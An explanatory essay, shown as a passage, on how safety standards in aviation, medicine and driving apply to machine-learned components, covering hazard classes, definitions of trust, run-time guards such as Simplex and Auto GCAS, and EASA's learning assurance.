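# Trust in AI and the Requirements of Safety-Critical Systems

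## What safety standards require and what it means to trust a component

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or seriously injure people. Examples include aircraft flight controls, nuclear shutdown systems, car brakes and the pumps that deliver drugs to hospital patients. Engineers have built computers into such systems for decades, and these industries follow much the same rule: nobody may depend on a component until its makers have produced strong evidence of how it will behave.

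Machine learning makes that rule hard to keep. A conventional program consists of instructions that people write and can read. Engineers train a machine-learned component, or model, by running a procedure that adjusts the numbers in a general-purpose mathematical structure until its outputs fit a large set of examples. The model can outperform any hand-written program, particularly at recognising images, speech or patterns in sensor data, but nobody can tell from its numbers how it will handle a new input. Anyone who uses it for a safety-critical function therefore accepts some exposure to failures that nobody has ruled out. People usually discuss this exposure under the name "trust in AI", a phrase with several meanings.

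### From hazard to assurance case

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) condense the traditional process into eight steps in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. Both were among the first to propose the structured safety arguments that regulators now expect.

Engineers start by describing the environment in which the machine will operate. For an autopilot, this includes the aircraft's aerodynamics, the weather, the sensors and how often each one fails, and the people who will use it. They then write system requirements, which describe effects in that environment but leave open how to achieve them. For example, an autopilot in altitude-hold mode must keep the aircraft within a certain distance of the chosen height. Next, engineers carry out a hazard analysis to find circumstances that carry an unacceptable risk of harm, such as the nose pitching down without a command. They use these hazards to write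 safety requirements, which limit how often a failure may happen and usually also call for layers of defence.

The fifth step, requirements validation, checks that the safety requirements eliminate or control every hazard. This step tends to take several rounds because fixes can introduce new hazards. For example, engineers who add a fire suppression system to the electronics bay must then consider what happens if that system fails.

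After that they specify how the system will work, build it, and verify it, meaning they show that the specification meets the requirements and that the finished product meets the specification. A longer report by the same pair, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), adds that engineers must show that any part of the product that does not derive from a requirement has no unacceptable effect. This duty matters a good deal for machine learning.

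The last step is the assurance case, a structured argument that links the evidence (test results, analyses, reviews) to the claim that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Assurance means justified confidence that a system will not fail in a given harmful way more often than a stated rate. Making a component more reliable helps, but it does not amount to assurance because it does not establish a defensible limit on the failure rate. The argument also has to cover the whole system in its setting. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the American regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and never certifies software separately.

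The same authors write that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, even though the methods are fairly elementary. They consist of code reviews, automatic inspection of the code, and testing, which are slow and expensive. The authors trace the failures to requirements validation and the steps that feed it. Their example is MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle to the airflow. Two aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the software responded to false readings from a single sensor. Nobody had dealt properly with the hazard of one bad sensor, and checking the code against its specification would not have exposed the omission.

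### How rare a failure has to be

Few failures warrant the most rigorous safety measures, so standards begin by grading the harm a failure could cause. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines five classes of failure for airliner systems and describes how rare the worse ones must be. The right-hand column below gives the matching level in DO-178C, the standard for airborne software.

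| Class of failure | Typical effect | How often it may happen | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Not expected even once in the life of all aircraft of the type | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people, or a crew too overloaded to do its job reliably | A few times in the life of all aircraft of the type | B |
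| Major | A significant loss of safety margin, possibly with injuries | Several times across a number of aircraft of the type | C |
| Minor | A slight loss of margin or a little extra work for the crew | Once or more in the life of each aircraft | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

The best-known number in the field, a limit of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, comes from the top row. Bloomfield and Rushby explain the reasoning behind it. All the aircraft of a modern type together make between 100 million and a billion flights of about an hour and a half each, or up to 1.5 billion hours in the air. An event that should not happen even once in that time must have a rate no worse than about one in a billion flight hours. The limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately. A billion hours is roughly 115,000 years, so testing alone cannot show that a system meets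 the limit.

Designers must also assume that any single element will fail during any one flight, however unlikely that is, and ensure that its failure would not be catastrophic. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the designers can show that they are independent. Two copies of a part with the same hidden flaw therefore do not count as two safeguards.

Failure rates suit parts that wear out, such as relays and hydraulic pumps, because these fail more or less at random and manufacturers can count the failures. But a software error is in the code from the first day and gives the same wrong result whenever the triggering inputs occur. Aviation instead controls software through the rigour of its development. Regulators call this development assurance, which covers all the planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected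 the errors in requirements, design and implementation. The software's level depends on the worst effect its failure could have. DO-178C lists 71 objectives for developers to satisfy at level A, 26 at level D and none at level E.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, grades functions by "safety integrity level", from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4, the most. A function in continuous use must fail dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours at SIL 1, and less than once in 100 million hours at SIL 4. DO-178C has no such figures, but Bloomfield and Rushby offer a rough translation. They put "modest" assurance at about 10⁻⁶ and "weak" assurance at about 10⁻³, match these to DO-178C levels C and D and to SILs 1 to 3, and reserve "strong" for 10⁻⁹. They call the allocation speculative. Even if each figure is off by a factor of ten, the top and bottom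 of the scale are still many thousands of times apart, and evidence that would satisfy an assessor at level D gives almost no support for placing a component at level A.

Targets also depend on what the public will tolerate. American drivers have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, so a self-driving car ten times safer would have about one, or one in about 33 million hours of driving at 30 miles an hour. Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, thought a tenfold improvement "nowhere near good enough". Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and he thought even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby think it plausible that the target should be a hundred or even a thousand times better than human drivers, which would be similar to the target for airliners.

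### Where machine learning breaks the chain

All of this presumes that engineers can trace a path from the hazard to the code. For example, a hospital infusion pump, which pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, is required to stop when air gets into the line. A programmer writes perhaps a dozen lines that read the bubble detector and halt the motor, a tester introduces a bubble, and a reviewer checks off the requirement, the code, the test and the result. In aviation, DO-178C makes this trail compulsory. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes its purpose as ensuring that the code fulfils every requirement and that there is no extraneous code. The trail has to run in both directions, so that someone can also start from any line of code and find the requirement that justifies it.

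Now suppose that a learned model sets the dose. Its developers trained it on the records of many thousands of patients, and it takes in a patient's age, weight, kidney function and breathing rate and puts out a flow rate. The code that runs it is a short loop of multiplications and additions, much like the code in a model that recognises cats. Its dosing behaviour comes from a large table of numbers set in training. A reviewer cannot point to the numbers that implement "give less to patients with failing kidneys", or trace any one number back to a requirement. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the problem, concludes that traceability can then no longer show that the implementation is complete. Developers must prove that anything not derived from a requirement is harmless, which in a normal project means a small amount of unused library code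 and here means the entire model.

Structural coverage analysis also fails for neural networks. It measures how much of the code the tests have exercised, and it catches functions that nobody thought to test. But one pass through a typical neural network runs nearly every line of its code, so coverage is close to complete after the first test or two, even though the engineer has learned nothing about how the network handles the remaining inputs. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) lists coverage and traceability as the points where machine learning is incompatible with the aviation standards.

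The industry's own assessment came from a joint committee that two standards bodies, SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, set up in 2019. Its first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), subtitled "Statement of Concerns", examines whether existing standards fit the way developers build learned systems. The committee later summarized the mismatch for an FAA meeting in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Conventional engineering relies on knowledge that people have written down as requirements and models, while machine learning relies on data. People design conventional software so that others can read and audit it, but they cannot directly understand the design inside a trained model. Because a machine produces the low-level design, nobody can trace it directly to the function's purpose.

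Reliance on data causes problems well before anyone writes code. Developers often use machine learning because they cannot write down the rule they need. For example, nobody has a complete definition of what a pedestrian looks like, or of which combinations of age, kidney function and breathing call for less morphine. The training data then serves as part of the specification. If the data is unbalanced or wrongly labelled, the product has something very like a requirements error, but the error does not appear in any document a reviewer could read.

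Bloomfield and Rushby argue that machine learning weakens specification and verification, because engineers lack strong knowledge of how a learned system works in any particular instance. Foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that developers adapt to many uses, also make the earlier steps harder, because the people who build the model do not know the environment where it will be used. Aviation had verification under control, but machine learning takes away much of what made it work. Machine learning also makes it no easier to get requirements right, and the accidents on record have come from problems with requirements.

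None of this bans machine learning. The FAA describes its guidance as one acceptable way to comply and will consider others, and *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems* explores certification at level D under the existing rules, where DO-178C requires no structural coverage. For more critical functions, the same joint committee is writing a dedicated standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The August 2025 draft covers only models that developers train on labelled examples and that stop learning before they enter service. Developers may not use it for functions that the hazard assessment places above level C, so the first issue will exclude every function whose failure is hazardous or catastrophic.

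Even that much is late. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still shows a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, was still working towards requirements for particular domains in September. Other industries have similar problems. A pump maker works to ISO 14971 for risk management and IEC 62304 for software, and the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) finds that, across sectors, what governments have issued on AI so far cannot by itself meet the stringent requirements of safety-critical systems.

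### What it means to trust a component

People who use a component when the evidence for it falls short are trusting it. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define trust as accepted dependence. One system depends on another to the extent that the other's dependability affects its own. Dependence ranges from none to total, where any failure of the second system causes the first to fail. Accepting dependence means judging its level acceptable, though people may make that judgment implicitly or without thinking, or even unwillingly when they have no alternative. The authors measure a system's trust in a component by the extent to which the system lacks means of tolerating the component's failures.

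In management research, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust between people as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control it. The paper distinguishes trust from predictability. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but no employee would trust that boss with bad news. The paper also distinguishes trust from cooperation, since a person may cooperate with someone they distrust if a third party will punish any cheating. The threat of punishment leaves little vulnerability and so no need for trust. The definition is limited to parties that seem to act with a will of their own. Mayer and his colleagues expect people to look for benevolence in such a party, among other qualities, and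 it is hard to see what a dosing model's benevolence would consist of.

In *Trust in automation*, written for people who design and operate machines, Lee and See (2004) treat trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automatic, will help you reach your goals when the situation is uncertain and you stand to lose something. For them, the practical question is calibration, or how well trust matches what the machine can actually do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capability, and distrust falls short of it. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty showed overtrust when they failed to step in after the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them.

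Lee and See also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. Another may rely on a system without much trust in it because the workload leaves no choice. Overreliance is also a behaviour. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, use the term for cases where people accept wrong outputs, or hand over decisions they should have kept, because they rely on a system more than its capabilities warrant.

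The dosing pump shows why the choice of definition matters. Suppose it delivers morphine, which can stop a patient's breathing if the dose is too high. If the model's output goes straight to the motor, the patient can receive any dose the model can produce. The designers have no way to tolerate an error, so by the engineers' definition they trust the model completely, even if they say they are cautious about AI. Now suppose they add a few lines of conventional code that block any flow above 5 millilitres an hour. The model makes errors just as often as before, but the largest ones can no longer reach the patient. The designers now trust the model only to avoid errors within the limit, such as giving 4 millilitres an hour to a frail patient who can safely take 2, or almost nothing to someone in severe pain.

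The nurse thinks little of the model but has eight patients and no time to work out doses by hand, so the nurse leaves the pump on. Lee and See would call this reliance without trust, while Avižienis and colleagues would call it unwilling trust. The patient is asleep and has no attitude towards the model, yet a wrong dose would kill the patient. Somebody else accepted the dependence on the patient's behalf. A survey of how nurses and patients feel about the pump would miss most of this. Attitudes matter a great deal for predicting whether staff will catch mistakes, but the patient's exposure to harm depends on the design and on what people do, so the engineers' definition is the right starting point for judging safety.

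It also distinguishes "trusted" from "trustworthy". A component is trusted if someone has accepted dependence on it, and trustworthy if it deserves that dependence, whether or not anyone accepts it. A hospital that buys the pump after an impressive demonstration trusts a model that may not be trustworthy. A second hospital might have a model with excellent evidence behind it that the nurses keep switching off. Reassuring the nurses would increase their trust without making the model more trustworthy. The National Academies committee seems to have had a similar distinction in mind when it declined to recommend that the public broadly trust safety-critical systems with learned components, and asked instead that people be told the risks and benefits.

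Bloomfield and Rushby, borrowing from the security writer Bruce Schneier, contrast the trust we have in a friend who posts a letter for us with the trust we have in the postal service. We trust the friend because we know their character and motives, and the postal service because of its rules, its management and the law. They argue that only this second, social kind of trust is appropriate for AI, and that people who extend the first kind to a fluent chatbot put themselves at risk. Once someone has written down what the system must do and treats each breach as a hazard, trustworthiness in this sense comes very close to assurance. This is an attractive way to connect the vocabularies of trust and assurance, but it still requires evidence that is rarely available for learned components.

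A hospital that accepts the dependence anyway exposes itself and its patients to several risks. A nurse who has seen a thousand sensible doses may not notice a wrong one. Staff who no longer calculate doses lose the skill they would need if the pump broke down, and Ibrahim and colleagues list this kind of deskilling among the long-term harms of AI in healthcare. The ward may begin to admit children, who are not represented in the evidence from adult patients. Someone may tamper with the software or with the readings it uses. If every hospital in the region buys the same model, one flaw can harm patients in all of them, and a separate checking model trained on the same records may well have the same flaw. The hospital usually has only the supplier's word for what data went into the model, which tests it passed and what the latest update changed.

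## The case for trusting the AI as little as possible

The few lines of code that keep the morphine pump below 5 millilitres an hour are an example of a guard, a simpler and better-assured component that checks the AI's behaviour while it runs and blocks or replaces unsafe outputs. Bloomfield and Rushby base their strategy on guards. They see no way at present to show that a learned component is free of dangerous faults, so they look for designs that can tolerate those faults. The AI does the skilled work, and the safety claim rests on conventionally engineered parts.

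### Two perspectives and the range between them

Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective. They contrast it with the trustworthiness perspective, which bases assurance for the AI itself on careful training, testing and built-in restrictions (evidence that aviation regulators call learning assurance). The two differ in how much credit the assurance case takes for the AI's good behaviour. This ranges from none, where the argument has to hold even if the AI does the worst possible thing at the worst possible moment, to full credit. They expect most real systems to fall somewhere in between.

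A pump designer who takes no credit for the dosing model must set the limit low enough that a continuous flow at that rate would harm nobody, but this may leave a patient in severe pain without enough morphine. If the designer keeps the limit at 5 millilitres, the design takes some credit for the model, and the designer must justify that with evidence.

Engineers have long treated some ordinary software this way, using commercial products and programs of uncertain origin inside critical systems but surrounding them with parts they could vouch for. Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of such architectures in the safety frameworks that companies and governments had published for advanced AI. The frameworks relied instead on adjusting the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby wrote "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse".

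Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, add an economic argument. If a separate safety function protects a chemical plant, an AI controller that misbehaves will trip that function and halt production. The owner then has a reliability problem, which is expensive but needs far less rigorous evidence than a safety problem. The safety function also does not depend on how the AI works, so engineers can retrain the model, or even let it keep learning in service, without redoing the safety argument. But a monitor that checks the AI's outputs limits the AI's performance, because it will reject any output it cannot recognise as safe, including some that are better than anything a conventional controller would produce.

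### How a guarded system works

Sorting a list is the simplest example. A program can sort the list with a fast, unverified routine, then check that the result is in order and contains the same items. If the check fails, the program discards the result and uses a slow routine proved correct, so bugs in the fast routine never cause a wrong answer.

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, applied this idea to control systems in a design called Simplex. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, traces the design to Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity." Crenshaw describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

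Control is harder than sorting because a moving machine cannot undo a bad output, so the guard has to act while there is still time to recover. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a car heading for a wall. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles an hour has not crashed yet, but it can no longer stop in time. The guard must therefore keep the car in a smaller "safe set" of states, from which the brakes can still stop it before the wall. If the car is *d* metres from the wall, travels at *v* metres per second and can brake at *a* metres per second squared, it is in the safe set when its stopping distance, *v*²/(2*a*), is no greater than *d*.

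Several times a second, the system goes through the same cycle:

1. The primary controller, which may be a neural network or a person, proposes a command, such as "accelerate".
2. The monitor calculates the state that the car would reach if it carried out that command.
3. The monitor tests whether the car could still stop from there.
4. If it could, the switching rule lets the command through. If not, the backup controller takes over and brakes.

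If the car starts in a safe state, it stays in one, because every command the monitor accepts leads to another safe state, and so does the backup. The proof doesn't depend on how the primary controller works, which is the main attraction of the design.

The proof still depends on the other parts of the system and on a safety margin. At 20 metres per second, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, plus another 6 if the guard and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond. On a wet road where braking falls to 5 metres per second squared, the total rises from 31 metres to 46. A guard set for a dry road will sometimes brake too late to avoid the wall, while one always set for a wet road will brake when the AI was handling the situation safely.

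An aircraft's motion is too complicated for such a simple formula. Its guard can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre for several seconds from the predicted state and check that the aircraft ends up somewhere safe. The further ahead it simulates, the more any error in the sensors or the model of the aircraft matters.

Winther and Fredriksen say the designers then have to prove that the monitor will detect trouble and hand over in time, that the backup can avoid the unsafe state, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the backup fail. Designers could easily overlook the last requirement, for example by running the backup on the same processor as an AI program that can freeze it.

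Aviation has a standard for this design, F3269. The first edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), offered guidance on the evidence that makers of unmanned aircraft could give a regulator. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), drops "unmanned" from its title. It presents run-time assurance, the usual name for guarding a system while it operates, as an alternative to design-time assurance for a complex function that lacks the normal evidence. ASTM still requires the guard's components to meet whatever assurance level the safety assessment sets, so developers must provide that evidence for a much smaller program instead of for the network.

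A guard adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for attackers. Hobbs and colleagues advise against one where a simple controller could do the whole job.

### Guards that have flown

The best-known guard in use is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service in late 2014 and protects pilots from crashing into the ground. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled the jet up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

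In Auto GCAS, the unreliable primary controller is the pilot. The monitor compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a stored map of the terrain, and the F-16 version has only one backup manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull. Engineers could verify a single fixed manoeuvre in advance, and pilots trusted it because it matched their own training. The system also monitors its own inputs. Hobbs and colleagues point out that if it acted on data from a failed navigation unit, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so it must not act when a subsystem it depends on has failed.

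The idea comes closer to machine learning in the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force uses as a flying test bed. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as an aircraft that an AI agent can fly in live air-to-air engagements, and links its recent flights to Air Combat Evolution, a programme run by the Pentagon research agency DARPA.

In September 2024 a team fitted this aircraft with a guard that blends commands instead of switching abruptly between them. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 tests over five flights. Far from any limit, the pilot's commands pass through almost unchanged. As the safety margin shrinks, the guard gives more weight to its backup, a level turn away from the boundary, and at zero margin the backup has full control. The pilot tried to fly below an altitude floor, above a ceiling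 and into forbidden airspace, and the guard prevented it every time.

The aircraft exceeded its 4 g load limit by fractions of a g because the real control system responded in a more complicated way than the guard's simplified model assumed. The aircraft also bobbed gently when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, and the guard began to intervene well above the floor. None of this endangered anyone, but it shows that a proof about a model applies to the real aircraft only as far as the model matches it. For the g limit, the team suggests a wider margin or a more detailed model.

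A human piloted those flights, and there is less evidence for guarding a learned pilot on the X-62A. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) placed a guard over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), but only in a simulation of the aircraft. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analysed the hazards of a planned flight test in which a network would fly in formation under a guard, with a human safety pilot ready to take over at any time. In principle, the guard's proof holds whoever or whatever is flying. But a network can change its commands much faster than a human pilot can, and the 2024 flights did not test the guard against such rapid changes.

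### What a guard adds, in numbers

Two components of modest reliability can make a fairly reliable system if they fail independently. Suppose an AI fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and its guard misses one such failure in 1,000. If these failures are independent, the system fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour, or once in 10 million hours.

Now suppose that 1% of the AI's failures occur in conditions that also blind the guard, such as low sun dazzling a camera they share. The guard catches none of that 1% and still misses one in 1,000 of the rest, so the rate becomes 10⁻⁴ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001), or about 1.1 in a million hours. The system is now eleven times as dangerous, although neither component is less reliable in other conditions. The table below gives the results for other percentages, and for a guard that fails only when blinded.

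| Share of AI failures that also blind the guard | Dangerous failures per million hours, if the guard misses 1 in 1,000 of the rest | The same, if the guard misses none of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 10.1 | 10.0 |

Once the shared failures reach 1%, perfecting the guard in every other respect removes less than a tenth of the risk. The money would be better spent separating the guard from the AI, with different sensors, power supplies, software and designers. Sharing a model or a supplier can undo that separation without anyone noticing.

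The share of dangerous AI failures in which the guard also fails is very hard to measure. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.1%, engineers would have to observe about 3,000 dangerous AI failures without the guard failing in any of them. At one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours, that would take 30 million hours. They could provoke failures in simulation instead, but only the kinds that somebody had thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby say there is no feasible way to validate that the AI and the guard fail independently, and no strong reason to believe they do, because some situations are hard for any system to interpret. In one case they cite, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who was thrown under a self-driving taxi and dragged for several yards. Probably no test set included such a case, and Bloomfield and Rushby do not expect strange cases to stop arising.

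The multiplication also places some trust in the AI, since it relies on the figure of one failure in 10,000 hours. A pure dependability case cannot use that figure, because the FAA's rule for single elements requires assuming that the AI may fail on any flight. A guard that misses one failure in 1,000 would then be far from adequate. Bloomfield and Rushby reserve their strongest claims for guards so thoroughly assured that engineers can reasonably believe they contain no faults. Only a small, simple program is likely to justify that belief, which limits what a guard can do.

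### Guards that have to perceive the world

Auto GCAS works because mountains don't move and can be mapped in advance. A guard that keeps a drone inside a fixed block of airspace can likewise get all the information it needs from an ordinary navigation system. But a guard for a car would have to find people on the road, who do not appear on any map, and engineers give that task to learned models.

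The main objection to the dependability perspective is that a guard can fail when the system's perception is wrong, and Bloomfield and Rushby take it seriously. They divide an autonomous system into a perception part, which builds a picture of the surroundings, and an action part, which decides what to do. A guard built from conventional software can check an action against the picture quite well. But if the perception part has missed a pedestrian, the guard will approve a path straight through that person.

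In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but over the next few seconds the software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. As a result, the tracking software never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same tracker would have been unable to check the car's course against hers.

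Designers must therefore choose between guards without machine learning, which can be assured but tend to be crude, and guards with it, which may behave acceptably but lack assurance. There are four replies that might make this choice less awkward.

**Diverse sensors.** A guard can use a different sensor and perform a simpler task. To choose a route, the AI must distinguish a cyclist from a parked van, but a guard may only need to detect that something is there. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier design, Perception Simplex, that detects obstacles with lidar (a laser scanner) and conventional geometry. Its designers proved that it detects any obstacle whose height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *x* is the distance and *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Detection of a low obstacle is therefore guaranteed only at close range,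 which limits how fast the car can travel and still be certain to stop in time.

This guard can respond only with a full stop, and it can hold a car back even when the AI has made no mistake. Bansal and colleagues propose two improvements. First, when the guard rejects a command, it reports to the AI which limit the command broke and brakes only if a second attempt also fails. Second, the guard may use the AI's lane markings to judge which obstacles matter, which safety standards normally forbid. The team allows this under stated conditions, and in the basic case no data passes between the lane detector and the AI's obstacle detector. This definition of independence covers only the flow of data, so two functions can satisfy it and still use the same camera. Glare might well disrupt both at once, which could bring back the 1% in the worked example.

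**Narrow operating conditions.** Engineers can also simplify the environment the guard has to handle. An autonomous shuttle bus on its own fenced track doesn't need sophisticated perception. Winther and Fredriksen suggest laying a cable in the road surface that simple sensors could follow to keep a car in its lane. For open roads, Bloomfield and Rushby propose several guards, each for a narrow set of conditions. Radar with emergency braking might suit dense traffic, while cameras that look further ahead, with conventional image processing and gentle speed control, might suit motorways. Another component then has to recognise which conditions apply, and it needs assurance too. Narrowing the conditions is probably the most dependable of the four replies, but somebody has to pay for the track or cable, and the vehicle can go to fewer places.

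**Checkable outputs.** When an AI system produces a plan, a timetable, a design or a piece of code, a conventional tool can often check the output, as in the sorting example. It then does not matter how the AI arrived at it. This approach fails when the output is too unusual for the tool, as with Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a lopsided aeroplane that an aerodynamic simulator cannot handle. Checking also does little for perception, because nobody can confirm that a road is empty without looking at it. A hospital's dose checker has a milder form of this problem, because it can confirm that a dose suits a patient of 70 kilograms but not that the patient weighs 70 kilograms.

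Nuclear power stations use several layers of protection. One system runs the plant efficiently, a second nudges it back when it approaches a limit, and a third shuts it down. The full safety claim rests only on the shutdown system, but the second layer makes costly shutdowns rare. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest the same layering for cars. If the main AI identifies an object ahead as an empty cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, a simple emergency system would treat the object as an unknown obstacle and brake hard at the last moment. A middle layer with its own AI perception could change lanes well before that as a precaution.

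This arrangement makes good use of components that nobody can fully assure, because the middle layer only has to reduce the number of emergency stops, and modest evidence is enough to show that it does. But the last layer still has to cover every hazard, and emergency braking does not. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an American study that sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories, and tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic braking helped somewhat with rear-end collisions but not at all with sideways collisions at junctions. So for a car on ordinary roads, the dependability perspective can currently offer strong assurance against some hazards and only weak assurance against the rest.

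### Safe states and false alarms

A guard also needs a safe state to put the machine in. A train can halt and a helicopter can land, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so its guard may have to fly it in circles over a safe area, which works only until the fuel runs low. A stationary car is safe only in the right place. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews.

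Some functions have no safe state. A hospital can pause a morphine pump for a while at little risk, but stopping a pump that delivers the drug keeping up a patient's blood pressure may kill the patient within minutes. So may stopping a ventilator for someone who cannot breathe unaided. In the last seconds of a landing, an aircraft may also have neither the height nor the speed for a recovery manoeuvre. Auto GCAS must not activate during landings or aerial refuelling.

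In these cases the backup has to keep doing the job. When an AI replaces older software, engineers can, as Winther and Fredriksen suggest, keep the old controller as the backup and accept its poorer performance for a while. But if no conventional controller has ever been able to do the task, the designers must rely on a person, count the AI itself towards the system's safety, or not attempt the task.

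False alarms also limit what a guard can achieve. An unnecessary emergency stop can cause a rear-end collision. If a guard brakes for no reason once in 1,000 hours, and one such stop in 1,000 causes a serious crash, the guard adds one serious crash per million hours, ten times the rate calculated for the whole system in the worked example. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the main system may also have to give up a safe manoeuvre because it would set off the emergency brake.

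How many false alarms people will tolerate depends on how much trouble each one causes. Passengers tolerate lift doors that quite often reopen for no reason, because they can always take the stairs. Fighter pilots are much less forgiving. One told researchers that a single false "fly-up", in which the aircraft pulls up with no ground ahead, would probably lead pilots to switch Auto GCAS off. Its designers therefore ranked their requirements for it in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. To find out what counted as interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they set a limit of 1.5 seconds before recovery becomes impossible. An alert pilot would have acted by then, so an intervention after that point is not a nuisance.

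The designers also gave pilots an off switch, which made them trust the system more. But the system provides no protection while it is off. If the operators in the worked example switched off their guard for one hour in every hundred, the rate of dangerous failures would rise to about 1.1 per million hours, the same rate as when 1% of the AI's failures kept the guard from detecting them.

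## The case for certifying the AI component itself

A guard that has to perceive the world may need a learned model of its own, in which case part of the safety argument depends on a neural network. Supporters of certifying the AI component accept this. They hold that the safety argument can rely on a learned component if its developers control the data, training and testing as strictly as the aviation industry controls code.

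Regulators accept conventional flight software based on how its developers worked, and supporters of certifying AI components want to apply the same approach to data. EASA, the European regulator, has set out objectives based on this idea, while the FAA prefers to decide what evidence is needed for each application. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer compare the two approaches in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* and want the regulators to agree on a common process. They work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, which have a commercial interest in getting such systems approved.

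EASA calls its approach learning assurance. The definition closely follows the one for development assurance but applies to errors in the learning process. It also requires the component to generalise, meaning that it performs well on new inputs, and to be robust, meaning that it still works well despite small disturbances. EASA developed the idea with Daedalean, a Zurich company that builds camera systems for aircraft and hoped to be the first through the process. EASA called their first joint report a major step in defining learning assurance.

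### How learning assurance works

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA adds a second V for the model's data, training and testing, making a W. A camera that warns pilots of other aircraft, like Daedalean's, shows what the extra work involves.

The developers begin with the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the component is meant to work. For the camera, these might be daylight, a range of heights, some haze but no cloud, and aircraft between 500 metres and 5 kilometres away. Every later step refers to these conditions. The FAA treats what a model does inside the domain as intended behaviour and what it does outside as unintended. A narrow domain makes the model easier to approve, but pilots can then rely on it in fewer conditions.

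Next, the developers write requirements for the data, including accuracy, completeness and correct labels, and check the data against them. A label is the answer attached to each example. If the person labelling a picture overlooks a distant glider, the network is trained to classify that glider as sky.

Completeness means that the data cover the whole domain, which is hard to achieve. Suppose the developers distinguish four kinds of light, five of terrain, four of sky, six types of aircraft and five distances. That makes 2,400 combinations. To be 95% confident that the camera misses fewer than 1% of aircraft in one combination, they need about 300 separate encounters without a miss, so the full set would take about 720,000. Few companies could fly that many. Developers therefore have to either argue that some combinations are alike or fill the gaps with simulated images, and they must justify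 either approach to the regulator.

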